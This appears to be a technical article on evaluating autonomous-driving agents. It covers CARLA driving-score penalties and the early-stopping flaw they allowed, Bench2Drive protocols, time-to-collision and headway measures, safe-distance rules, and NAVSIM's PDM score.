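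Cornelisse and colleagues report both for two agents trained in self-play, driving among copies of themselves as in Gigaflow. The first learned from a simple reward alone, while the second was also trained to stay close to a small sample of human driving. The first had at-fault collisions in 2.1 percent of scenarios, and 23.3 percent of its collisions exceeded 15 mph (6.7 metres per second), above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. The second had at-fault collisions in 0.6 percent of scenarios, and 2.0 percent of its collisions exceeded that threshold. The average Δv differs much less, at 2.10 metres per second for the first and 1.78 for the second. The 2.10 also looks too low, because the paper reports that 23.3 percent of the first agent's collisions exceeded 6.7 metres per second and another 38.3 percent exceeded 2.2, which would make the average at least 2.4.

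### Which collisions count as the agent's fault

In those tests, the other vehicles replayed recorded paths and could drive into the agent from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore also counted at-fault collisions, using a rule from the NAVSIM benchmark. The agent is at fault if the other vehicle is in front of it at impact and the agent is moving towards that vehicle.

Counting only at-fault collisions, still as a share of scenarios, reverses the ranking of two agents. SMART, which learned from 52 days of recorded human driving, collided in 4.4 percent of scenarios, compared with 2.7 percent for the self-play agent, which used no human data. SMART had at-fault collisions in 1.6 percent of scenarios, and the self-play agent in 2.1 percent.

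The at-fault count seems fairer when the other traffic cannot react, but the rule is crude. A car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind is not counted as at fault, and neither is one that cuts in and gets hit in the side. Cornelisse and colleagues also note that some at-fault collisions happened because a replayed vehicle cut in so abruptly that the agent could hardly have avoided it. Reporting both counts shows how much the result depends on the rule.

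### The CARLA driving score

The driving score multiplies route completion by an infraction penalty, which brings these counts together. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the penalty for each route as

infraction penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions)

The penalty starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The previous rule, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction.

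| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Score in 2.1 for a finished route with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 58.8 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Failing to get past a blocked scenario within 4 minutes | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
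| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | 0.70 at worst | Up to 0.40 | 71.4 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80.0 |

A single infraction costs almost the same under both rules. The difference grows with the number of infractions. Take a car that finishes its route with one vehicle collision and one red light:

- Version 2.0: 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42
- Version 2.1: 100 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 100 / 2.1 = 47.6

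With ten vehicle collisions, the car would score 0.6 under the old rule and 12.5 under the new one.

CARLA gives no credit for distance driven off the road, deducting that share of the route through the penalty. Some events end the route immediately, such as straying more than 30 metres from it or taking no action for 180 simulated seconds. The car keeps the route completion it had reached, and CARLA applies no separate coefficient for these events.

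The leaderboard then averages the driving scores of all routes. Multiplying the average route completion by the average penalty would give a different result, because a car often commits the most infractions on the routes where it gets furthest.

### What the weights assert

Under version 2.1, a pedestrian collision adds 1.0 to the denominator and running a red light adds 0.4, so the collision counts 2.5 times as much. A car that finishes after hitting two pedestrians therefore scores 33.3, the same as one that finishes after running five red lights. Under version 2.0, a pedestrian collision counted for less relative to a red light. Two pedestrian collisions reduced the score to 25, and four red lights reduced it to 24.

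The leaderboard's organisers chose these numbers, ranking the infractions by severity but citing no injury data or survey from which they derived the values. The weights also don't depend on how hard the car hit, so a pedestrian collision at walking pace carries the same penalty as one at 50 km/h. Driving too slowly can be penalised as heavily as running a red light, which makes sense for discouraging timid driving on a benchmark but is hard to justify on safety grounds.

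Rankings can depend on these choices. Suppose agent A hits one pedestrian per route, agent B runs three red lights per route, and both finish every route. A scores 50 and B scores 45.5. If the pedestrian coefficient were 2 instead of 1, A would score 33.3 and rank below B. The counts by type are worth publishing next to the score because readers can then repeat this calculation with their own weights.

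### Why it paid to stop early

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) analysed a flaw in the old rule and then exploited it. Each kilometre adds the same amount to route completion, but if infractions occur at a steady rate, each kilometre also shrinks the penalty multiplier by a constant factor. After enough kilometres, driving further lowers the driving score.

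Let I be the factor by which each kilometre multiplies the penalty, and L the length of the route. After d kilometres, the expected score is roughly

score = 100 × (d / L) × I^d

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop:

d = −1 / ln I

Suppose I is 0.8, the value for one missed stop sign per kilometre. On a 12 km route, a car that finishes scores 100 × 0.8^12 = 6.9. The score is highest if the car stops after 1 / 0.223, or about 4.5 km. It has then completed 37.5 percent of the route and scores 37.5 × 0.8^4.5 = 13.7, about twice the score for finishing.

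Zimmerlin and colleagues state that stopping early improves the driving score when I is below 0.907, but that threshold holds only for the route length they assumed, 10.295 km. Stopping early helps if the best stopping point comes before the end of the route, which happens when I is below e^(−1/L), where L is the route length in kilometers. The threshold is therefore 0.907 for a 10.295 km route and 0.920 for a 12 km route.

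For a route of any length, stopping early raises the driving score when the expected penalty multiplier for the whole route is below 1/e, or about 0.37. Two vehicle collisions are enough to bring it below that threshold, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

They then tried it with their own version of TransFuser++ on CARLA's 20 validation routes, which average 12.4 km. They estimated I at 0.43, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 km, but had the car stop after 1.5 km.

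| Same agent | Route completion | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops after 1.5 km | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

The score rose fivefold although the car drove no better. For a version of the agent that had not seen the test town in training, it rose from 1.08 to 3.73. Zimmerlin and colleagues also note that no good submission to the official test server had completed more than 18.1 percent of its routes, and infer that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. Some of those cars may have got stuck, but under the old rule getting stuck early was also an advantage.

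CARLA's organisers gave this strategy as their reason for changing the formula. They describe the new penalty as linear, although only its denominator is. If the infractions add c to the denominator per kilometre, then

score = 100 × (d / L) / (1 + c × d)

The derivative is (100 / L) / (1 + c × d)², which is positive, so at a steady infraction rate the expected score always rises with distance. With one missed stop sign per kilometre, c is 0.25, and the car on the 12 km route now scores 17.6 if it stops after 4.5 km and 25 if it finishes.

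The incentive to finish can still be weak. If a car's infractions accumulate at a steady rate and would add 10 to the denominator over the full route, stopping halfway gives 8.3 points and finishing gives 9.1. The advantage of finishing also depends on that steady rate. A car that has completed 90 percent of a route without an infraction has 90 points. If the last stretch carries a one in four chance of hitting a pedestrian, driving on scores an average of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 87.5, which is less than the car would get by stopping.

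### The normalised driving score

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which is to compute the penalty from infractions per kilometre instead of from their total number:

normalised driving score = route completion × I

At a steady infraction rate, I stays constant, so the score rises linearly with distance. Routes of different lengths also become comparable. An agent that misses one stop sign per kilometre would score 80 on a completed route of either 1 km or 12 km, whereas under version 2.1 it would score 80 on the 1 km route and 25 on the 12 km route.

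In their experiments, they multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2 to keep the scores in a familiar range, so one vehicle collision per kilometre leaves 12 percent of the score instead of 60. On this scale, the car that drives on scores 4.94, and the car that stops early scores about 2 when its averages are multiplied. The method's weakness is that rates are unstable over very short distances. For example, a car that crashes once in its first 100 metres and then gets stuck has ten collisions per kilometre.

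*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses the normalised score for the long validation routes, where an agent usually commits several infractions and the official driving score becomes inconsistent. It keeps the official score for shorter routes.

### Bench2Drive and its two protocols

Another way to reduce the effect of route length is to use short routes. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent on 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one situation such as a cut-in or a parked obstacle. The routes cover 44 kinds of situation, with five routes for each. Short routes also let researchers report results by skill. TransFuser++, for example, succeeded on 83 percent of the emergency braking routes but only 40 percent of those that required giving way.

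Bench2Drive reports a success rate and the driving score with the old multiplicative penalty. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it in the allotted time without an infraction. Jia and colleagues show how sharply infractions lower the driving score by comparing three runs that each complete 90 percent of a route. The runs with zero, one and two red-light violations score 90, 63 and 44.1, respectively. All three count as failures under the success rate, which needs no weights but can't distinguish a run that fails just short of the finish from one that crashes at the start.

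Driving score and success rate often disagree, because driving score gives partial credit and success rate counts only routes driven without a fault. In Jia and colleagues' first results, an agent called VAD had a slightly higher driving score than TCP-traj (39.42 against 36.78) but a much lower success rate (10.00 percent against 26.82 percent).

Published Bench2Drive scores also come from two protocols, which *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* describes. The CARLA protocol multiplies the driving score by 0.70 for each instance of slow driving. The Bench2Drive protocol counts slow driving in a separate efficiency measure and has a looser time limit. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first protocol and 73.86 under the second. SafeDrive scores 66.77 under the second, so a table that mixed the two protocols could rank Hydra-NeXt above or below it. A Bench2Drive score reported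 without its protocol can't be reliably compared with scores within about 10 points of it.

### Top results

These are among the best Bench2Drive results published up to April 2026. The last three agents receive exact positions from the simulator instead of working from cameras and other sensors, so they belong in a separate ranking.

| Agent | Input | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
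| SparseDriveV2 | Sensors | 89.15 | 70.00% |
| DiffRefiner | Sensors | 87.10 | 71.40% |
| HiP-AD | Sensors | 86.77 | 69.09% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions | 92.4 | 83.8% |
| Think2Drive | Exact positions | 91.85 | 85.41% |
| PDM-Lite (hand-written rules) | Exact positions | 97.02 | 92.27% |

In both groups of learned agents, the agent with the highest driving score does not have the highest success rate. The gaps are small, and chance could explain some of them.

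Agents that score near 90 may still be unable to handle a long drive. In a single paper, TransFuser++ scored 84.21 on Bench2Drive but 0.96 on the 12 km validation routes. Each of those routes contains around 100 situations. Because the penalties multiply, an average loss of 3 percent per situation leaves 0.97^100 of the score, or about 5 points out of 100. The normalised scores for the same routes are 4.94 for TransFuser++, 28.6 for PlanT 2.0 and 61.55 for PDM-Lite.

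## Measuring near misses with time-to-collision and headway

Sometimes a drive ends without a collision only because another driver braked in time, and a count of infractions doesn't show this. Near-miss measures, which traffic engineers call surrogate safety measures, quantify how close two road users came to a crash.

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed grading traffic events by the time left until the two vehicles would collide. For two vehicles in one lane, this time-to-collision (TTC) is

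TTC = gap / (speed of rear vehicle − speed of front vehicle)

The gap runs from the front bumper of the rear vehicle to the rear bumper of the front vehicle. When the gap isn't closing, TTC counts as infinite.

Headway needs only the gap and one speed:

distance headway = gap in metres

time headway = gap / speed of rear vehicle

Many traffic engineers measure headway from the front bumper of the lead vehicle to the front bumper of the follower, so it includes the lead vehicle's length. They call the time between the lead vehicle's rear bumper and the follower's front bumper the "time gap". For a 4.5-metre car at 30 metres per second, the two differ by 0.15 seconds, so a published headway should come with its definition.

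Required deceleration is how hard the rear vehicle must brake, starting now, to match the front vehicle's speed just before touching it:

required deceleration = (speed difference)² / (2 × gap)

### Why TTC and headway can disagree

Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 20 metres behind another car.

| Measure | Front car at 25 m/s | Front car at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 20 / 5 = 4 s | Infinite |
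| Time gap | 20 / 30 = 0.67 s | 0.67 s |
| Required deceleration | 25 / 40 = 0.625 m/s² | 0 |

With the front car at 25 metres per second, the rear car needs only very gentle braking to avoid a collision. With both cars at 30, it needs none unless the front car slows down. Suppose the front car brakes at 6 m/s² and the rear driver takes two seconds to react. By then the gap is 8 metres, the speed difference is 12 metres per second and the TTC has fallen from infinite to 0.67 seconds. Even if the front car stops braking at that moment, the rear car must brake at 9 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road.

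TTC therefore describes a collision course that already exists, while the time gap describes how much room there is if one develops. Vogel (2003), in *A comparison of headway and time to collision as safety indicators*, concluded that the two are independent. This is largely because the front car's speed appears in the formula for TTC but not in the one for headway. The independence can't be complete, though. Unless the front car is reversing, the speed difference is at most the rear car's speed, so TTC is never shorter than the time gap. A TTC below 1 second means the time gap is also below 1 second, but a car tailgating at the same speed as the car in front has a short time gap and an infinite TTC.

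An experiment with a real planner also suggests that each measure provides information the other lacks. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner built for the self-driving company Motional. It scores possible movements using several inputs, including TTC and, separately, the distance and speed of the car ahead. In simulation on recorded Las Vegas traffic, the planner's rate of collisions with vehicles in front was 0.001, and its rate of driving too close behind another vehicle was 0.015. Removing the TTC input raised these rates to 0.055 and 0.070, while removing the distance and speed input raised them to 0.004 and 0.035.

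The shortest safe headway depends on whether a human or an automated system is driving. A human driver could hardly react within 0.5 seconds, but *Evaluation of safety indicators for truck platooning* uses data from two trucks that drove that far apart under automated control for 8 hours, in ordinary traffic on Belgian and Dutch highways.

### Turning a whole drive into one number

TTC changes from moment to moment, so an evaluator has to summarise it. Averaging doesn't work because the value is infinite whenever the gap isn't closing. The inverse, 1/TTC, avoids this problem because it is zero at those moments.

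The simplest summary is the minimum TTC of the episode. *Extended time-to-collision measures for road traffic safety assessment* (Minderhoud and Bovy, 2001) proposed two indicators that instead use the vehicle's whole path over a period. Time-exposed TTC is the time that TTC spends below a threshold. Time-integrated TTC adds up (threshold − TTC) over that time, so it also reflects how far TTC fell below the threshold.

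Suppose two agents each drive for 100 seconds. Agent A's TTC drops to 0.8 seconds for half a second, and agent B's stays at 1.4 seconds for six seconds. For the rest of the drive, neither agent is closing on another road user.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B | Worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum TTC | 0.8 s | 1.4 s | A |
| Time below 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 6 s | B |
| Share of time below 1.5 s | 0.5% | 6% | B |
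| Time-integrated TTC, threshold 1.5 s | 0.35 s² | 0.60 s² | B |
| Time below 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 0 s | A |
| Time below 0.5 s | 0 s | 0 s | Neither |

The minimum depends on a single instant, so one faulty position reading can set it. It also can't rise as a drive goes on, which makes longer drives look worse. Driving on an empty road lowers the share of time below a threshold, which makes an agent look safer. If agent B drove another 900 seconds on an empty road, its share would fall from 6 percent to 0.6 percent. Dividing the time below the threshold by the time spent behind another vehicle gives a fairer comparison.

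### What the threshold does to the result

Published TTC thresholds differ by up to a factor of three. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), a benchmark of 300,000 driving scenarios written by language models, sets 0.5 seconds as unsafe and 1.0 second as a near miss. Phan-Minh and colleagues required TTC to stay above 0.95 seconds throughout. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) gives 1.5 seconds as a common threshold in traffic research. Agent A above would pass only at 0.5 seconds, while agent B would pass at every threshold except 1.5 seconds.

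Ferrag and colleagues describe their values as consistent with traffic safety standards, but 0.5 seconds is lenient compared with 1.5. The near-miss threshold also doesn't affect their final labels. An episode with a minimum TTC of 0.6 seconds still gets a "safe" label if the car stops at a red light and later crosses on green.

Another problem is that the formula divides the difference between the two vehicles' positions by their speed difference, without subtracting a vehicle length. If those positions are the vehicles' centres, two 5-metre cars closing at 5 metres per second have a TTC of 1 second when their bumpers touch. The score would therefore register the collision but no low TTC before it.

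A fixed threshold also covers very different amounts of danger. Combining the formulas for TTC and required deceleration gives

required deceleration = speed difference / (2 × TTC)

At a TTC of 1 second, a car closing at 2 metres per second needs to brake at only 1 m/s², but one closing at 15 metres per second needs 7.5 m/s², which is an emergency stop. Phan-Minh and colleagues derived their thresholds from an expert's driving and adjusted them after tests on the Las Vegas Strip, where the car exceeded 9.64 metres per second in only about 18 percent of the recorded scenarios. A limit of 0.95 seconds may suit that traffic, but it would be too short for a motorway. *Varying critical time to collision* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2023) raises the converse problem that most research on critical TTC concerns cars following each other on highways and may not fit city driving, where vehicles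 often interact from the side.

The truck platooning study used a better method for choosing a threshold. It measured missed dangers in emergency-braking tests and false alarms in ordinary platoon driving, then looked for thresholds that minimized missed dangers. An evaluator without such tests can at least report results at several thresholds. This also helps readers interpret combined scores that include TTC, such as the PDM score.

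### Changing speeds and crossing paths

TTC assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed and direction. *HERMES* (Islam and Das, 2026) reports that, at city intersections, this assumption causes false alarms when a driver is already braking or turning away, and missed hazards when the danger isn't yet apparent from the vehicles' current motion. The paper also cites a finding that TTC becomes less reliable for predictions more than about two seconds ahead.

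Modified TTC adds acceleration. It is the smallest positive time t that solves

gap = speed difference × t + ½ × (rear acceleration − front acceleration) × t²

In the motorway example with both cars at 30 metres per second, ordinary TTC is still infinite at the instant the front car starts braking at 6 m/s², but modified TTC is √(40/6), or 2.6 seconds.

*AI2-Active Safety* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) predicts several possible paths for each surrounding vehicle and assigns each path a probability, which gives a distribution of TTC values instead of one number. The result depends on the prediction model, so two evaluators with different models could score the same drive differently. Required deceleration is simpler and directly measures how hard a vehicle must brake to avoid a collision, although its basic form also assumes that the vehicle in front keeps its speed.

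When paths cross, the single-lane formula doesn't apply because neither vehicle is following the other. The usual measure is post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it. If a cyclist clears the area at 10.0 seconds and a car enters it at 11.2, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Salah and colleagues mention thresholds of up to 6 seconds, so PET and TTC limits aren't interchangeable.

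Post-encroachment time (PET) requires no assumption about future motion, but it can only be calculated after the encounter, so it can be used to score a finished test but not to warn a driver. A bigger weakness for scoring is that it depends on both road users passing through the area where their paths cross. If the car makes an emergency stop just short of the cyclist and waits there for ten seconds, the PET is above ten seconds and the encounter looks harmless, although required deceleration would show the emergency stop.

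### Sideswipes and slow traffic

If two cars travel side by side at the same speed and one drifts towards the other, ordinary TTC is infinite. Two-dimensional TTC handles this by computing one time to contact along the road and another across it. Each time is valid only if the vehicles would also overlap in the other direction at that moment, and two-dimensional TTC is the shorter valid time. If the gap between the cars is 1 metre and closes at 0.5 metres per second, two-dimensional TTC is 2 seconds.

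Time-to-collision is harder to calculate for a truck with a trailer, because the two can point in different directions. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that treats the truck and trailer separately and tests it on 30 simulated cut-ins in CARLA. The new version identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, compared with 7 for the existing two-dimensional formula, and reduced the average error in predicted collision time by about 20 percent. The difference in collisions identified is large, though 15 simulated collisions is a small sample.

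The choice of formula matters even in conflicts other than sideswipes. Salah and colleagues report that one-dimensional TTC values can differ from higher-dimensional ones by roughly 20 percent when TTC is below 1.5 seconds. An error of that size would turn a TTC of 1.0 second into 0.8 seconds, moving it below a 0.95-second threshold.

In slow traffic, TTC stays high even at very short distances because the speed difference is so small. When a car approaches a stationary one at 0.5 metres per second, its TTC doesn't fall below 0.95 seconds until the gap is less than half a metre. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore added a separate check that the car stays at least 1.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead.

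### Hidden road users and measurement errors

An evaluator can compute TTC only for detected road users. If the detections come from the agent itself, an agent that fails to detect a pedestrian gets a perfect score for that encounter. In a simulator, the evaluator can use the true positions instead. On a real road, independent sensors help, but they also lose track of people and vehicles behind obstacles. Salah and colleagues note that tracking failures tend to cluster where two road users are negotiating who goes first, which is where near misses happen.

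Even when calculated from true positions, TTC can miss the risk that someone hidden from view will step into the road. Suppose a car passes a parked van at 14 metres per second, and the van hides anyone about to step out 15 metres ahead. With a one-second response and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 14 + 14 = 28 metres to stop. If nobody steps out, the TTC remains infinite and the drive looks safe. Comparing the car's stopping distance with the distance it can see would show the risk.

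Small measurement errors also have a large effect, because TTC divides the gap by the difference between two speeds. In the example with a TTC of 4 seconds, an error of up to 1 metre per second in the speed difference can put the result anywhere from 3.3 to 5 seconds. A tracker that calculates speed from two positions 0.1 seconds apart makes an error that large if one position is off by only 10 centimetres.

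Filters that smooth the recorded paths reduce these errors, but heavy smoothing can make a real near miss look less severe. Islam and Das cite evidence that PET computed automatically from video is generally more robust than TTC, although both were less reliable than values from ground-truth paths.

### Rules for a safe distance

A formal safe-distance rule asks whether a vehicle could avoid a crash under stated worst-case assumptions. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. For two cars in one lane, and leaving out the acceleration that the full rule allows during the response time, the minimum gap is

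safe gap = v_rear × response time + v_rear² / (2 × b_rear) − v_front² / (2 × b_front)

Here v is speed, b_rear is the braking the rear car can be relied on to apply, and b_front is the hardest braking expected from the front car. If both cars drive at 30 metres per second, with a response time of 1 second, b_rear = 4 m/s² and b_front = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 30 + 112.5 − 56.25, or about 86 metres. The 20-metre gap is far shorter than this, although its TTC is infinite.

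The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that snow can cut tyre grip by half or more. Halving both braking values raises the safe gap to 142.5 metres. A rule with fixed values is therefore too lax on snow or needlessly cautious on dry asphalt. Yang and colleagues use a model that assesses the road surface and visibility from the front camera and adjusts the limits accordingly. An evaluator who applies a safe-distance rule to recorded drives must also choose braking values, and should publish them.

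### Do near misses predict crashes?

All these measures are based on the idea that near misses have similar causes to crashes and happen often enough to count. *Traffic Conflicts*, an early paper on the method, reported that conflicts observed at a range of rural and urban intersections correlated well with long-term accident records. Those conflicts were identified by a road user having to take evasive action, not by TTC values calculated from recorded paths.

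Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, ran a much larger test using hard braking. They compared braking events from cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California (about 1.3 million crashes) and 65,500 in Virginia (about 428,000 crashes). Their statistical model accounted for traffic volume, road type, number of lanes, ramps and other road features.

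Segments with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile in both states, but the increase was much smaller in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the hard-braking rate is associated with about 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California. Both results are statistically significant. Li and colleagues call the relationship strong, but that is hard to reconcile with the California figure.

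The study also compares places, not drivers. The braking data came from September 2025 and the crash data from earlier years, so the link can reflect only things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits. One short stretch of freeway in California, where traffic merges and exits within 100 metres, had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for the state's freeways. Careful and careless drivers alike probably brake hard there. The study therefore doesn't show that an agent that brakes hard more often than another will crash more often on the same road.

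Another approach estimates crashes from the near misses themselves, using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with rare events. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits a curve to the lowest TTC values and extends it to zero, where a crash occurs. It then scales the result from the hours observed to a full year. With a threshold u, the probability that a conflict ends in a crash is

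P(crash) = (1 + ξ × u / σ)^(−1/ξ)

The data determine σ, which describes the spread of the values, and ξ, which describes the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ).

The estimate can be extremely sensitive to ξ. Suppose an evaluator observes 200 conflicts below 1.5 seconds in 10 hours, and σ is 0.15 seconds.

| Shape ξ | P(crash) per conflict | Predicted crashes per year |
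|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000045 | 8 |
| −0.05 | 0.00000095 | 0.17 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With 200 conflicts, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so it is hard to tell from the data whether to expect eight crashes a year or none. Collecting more data and sharing information between sites reduce the uncertainty, but a prediction without an error range is still of little use.

Researchers have also applied extreme value theory to data from automated cars. According to Salah and colleagues, *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) uses two-dimensional TTC from Waymo's sensor data to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) adds near misses with kerbs and barriers. Both papers use automated cars mainly as moving sensors to estimate how risky a road is.

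Using near misses to judge an automated driver would require evidence that driving systems with more near misses later have more crashes. Such evidence seems to be lacking so far. Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes. Near-crashes and crashes must have similar causes, and their frequencies must be strongly correlated. The first condition is doubtful for automated cars. A car that doesn't detect a stationary trailer may drive into it without braking, even after thousands of kilometres without a near miss.

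### When a low TTC is not the agent's fault

The main argument for near-miss measures is that crashes are too rare for developers to wait for enough of them before judging each new version of an agent. In Li and colleagues' data, 18 times as many road segments had hard-braking events as had reported crashes.

A low TTC isn't always evidence of bad driving. Suppose another car cuts in 6 metres ahead of the agent, travelling 8 metres per second slower. The TTC starts at 0.75 seconds. If the agent brakes at 6 m/s² at once, it avoids the crash with 67 centimetres to spare, but its TTC falls to about 0.47 seconds on the way. The agent would fail every threshold above, including the lenient one of 0.5 seconds, even though its response was close to the best possible.

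The at-fault rule that Cornelisse and colleagues used for collisions doesn't help here because it blames the agent for closing on the car ahead, even though that car cut in. A safe-distance rule works better if the evaluator also records which vehicle made the gap too short and whether the agent then braked as the rule requires.

Recorded traffic makes the problem worse because the other vehicles don't respond to the agent. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore treat their safety score as a lower bound. As a check, an evaluator can run a competent reference driver through the same cut-ins. If its minimum TTC is just as low, the scenario is probably the cause, and the evaluator can compare how quickly each driver restored a safe gap.

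## Scoring plans against recorded drives, and training agents on the score

Camera-based driving policies often output a plan, which is a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. Developers can score such a plan in open loop by checking it against the road and traffic in a recorded human drive.

The main attraction of recorded drives is their real camera images. These are hard to match in a closed-loop test, because the simulated car soon leaves the recorded path and the tester has to generate images from its new position. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) consider such images expensive to produce and still too unlike real ones. In their NAVSIM benchmark, the agent makes only one four-second plan per scene, so the recorded images are enough.

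NAVSIM also always gives identical plans identical scores. The scores of three separately trained copies of TransFuser, an imitation-learning planner, had a standard deviation of 0.56 points out of 100. On the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports a variation of about 5 points between runs of one model.

### Displacement error

The simplest score for a plan is displacement error, the distance between the planned position and the human driver's recorded position at the same moment. It is commonly reported as the mean over all planned times (average displacement error, or ADE) or as the value at the last planned time (final displacement error, or FDE).

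Suppose a human drives at 10 metres per second past a row of parked cars, and a plan gives a position every half second for 4 seconds. A plan that follows the same line at 8 metres per second has an ADE of 4.5 metres and an FDE of 8 metres. A plan that keeps the human's speed but runs 1 metre to the side, into the parked cars, has an ADE and FDE of 1 metre. Displacement error therefore rates the plan that crashes as much better than the slower one.

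A planner can get a low displacement error without any view of the road. AD-MLP, a small network that receives only the car's motion, reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. Dauner and colleagues note that about 75 percent of nuScenes scenarios are simple straight driving. Most planners tested on nuScenes also receive a direction command based on where the human driver ended up, which reveals part of the answer.

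To avoid this, NAVSIM excludes scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, and scenes in which the human driver scored badly, often because of faulty labels. Holding speed and direction earns 79 out of 100 on NAVSIM's score with the unfiltered recordings and 22 with the filtered ones. Two NAVSIM-style scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of scenes.

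### The PDM score

NAVSIM's PDM score (PDMS) is named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same scoring function to choose between possible movements. To score a plan, NAVSIM simulates four seconds of driving in steps of a tenth of a second. A standard controller steers a simple model of the car along the plan, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. NAVSIM then computes five subscores from the car's simulated motion.

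| Subscore | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 | Multiplies the score |
| Drivable area (DAC) | 0 if the car leaves the road, otherwise 1 | Multiplies the score |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance along the route as a fraction of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover | Weight 5 |
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | 0 if TTC ever falls below a threshold, otherwise 1 | Weight 5 |
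| Comfort (C) | 0 if acceleration, jerk or turning exceeds a limit, otherwise 1 | Weight 2 |

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The benchmark's result is the average PDMS over all scenes, which papers report as a fraction or out of 100.

| Plan | Calculation | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, with progress 0.8 | (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 0.917 |
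| The same plan, failing TTC | (4 + 0 + 2) / 12 | 0.5 |
| Stays parked and passes every check except progress | (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 0.583 |
| Leaves the road or hits a pedestrian | 0 × (...) | 0 |

Unlike CARLA's driving score, PDMS ranks the parked car above the crash, so it passes the preference check that Knox and colleagues applied to rewards. It does much worse on their check of risk tolerance. If a parked car earns 0.583, a successful plan earns 0.917 and a crash earns 0, a planner can match the parked car's average score by succeeding on 64 percent of its four-second plans (0.583 / 0.917), which means it could crash on more than a third of them.

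The human drivers score 94.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM's test scenes. They lose nearly all of the missing points on progress, where they score 87.5 because the reference planner often travels farther. DriveSuprim, a learned planner, scores 91.3 on progress. A planner can therefore gain points relative to the human drivers by covering more distance in four seconds, which isn't obviously better driving.

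The weights in any combined score are a choice. Dauner and colleagues took theirs from the rule-based planner and a 2023 competition, and found that the top three entries in NAVSIM's 2024 competition kept their ranks under equal weights. They are more concerned about what the formula leaves out, such as traffic lights and stop signs.

### What the extended score adds

The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score, EPDMS, which *DriveWLA* (2026) gives as

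EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

The new terms are:

- driving direction (DDC), which is 1 if the car covers less than 2 metres against the traffic direction within any one second, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres, and 0 for more;
- traffic lights (TLC), which is 0 if the car runs a red light;
- lane keeping (LK), which is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for 2 seconds outside intersections;
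- history comfort (HC), which applies the comfort limits to the car's recorded past and planned future together;
- extended comfort (EC), which is 0 if two successive plans call for clearly different acceleration, jerk or turning at the same moments.

The safe plan with progress 0.8 now scores 15/16, or 0.938, if it passes everything else. It scores 0.813 if it fails lane keeping and 0 if it runs a red light. EPDMS also cancels most penalties in scenes where the human driver broke the same rule.

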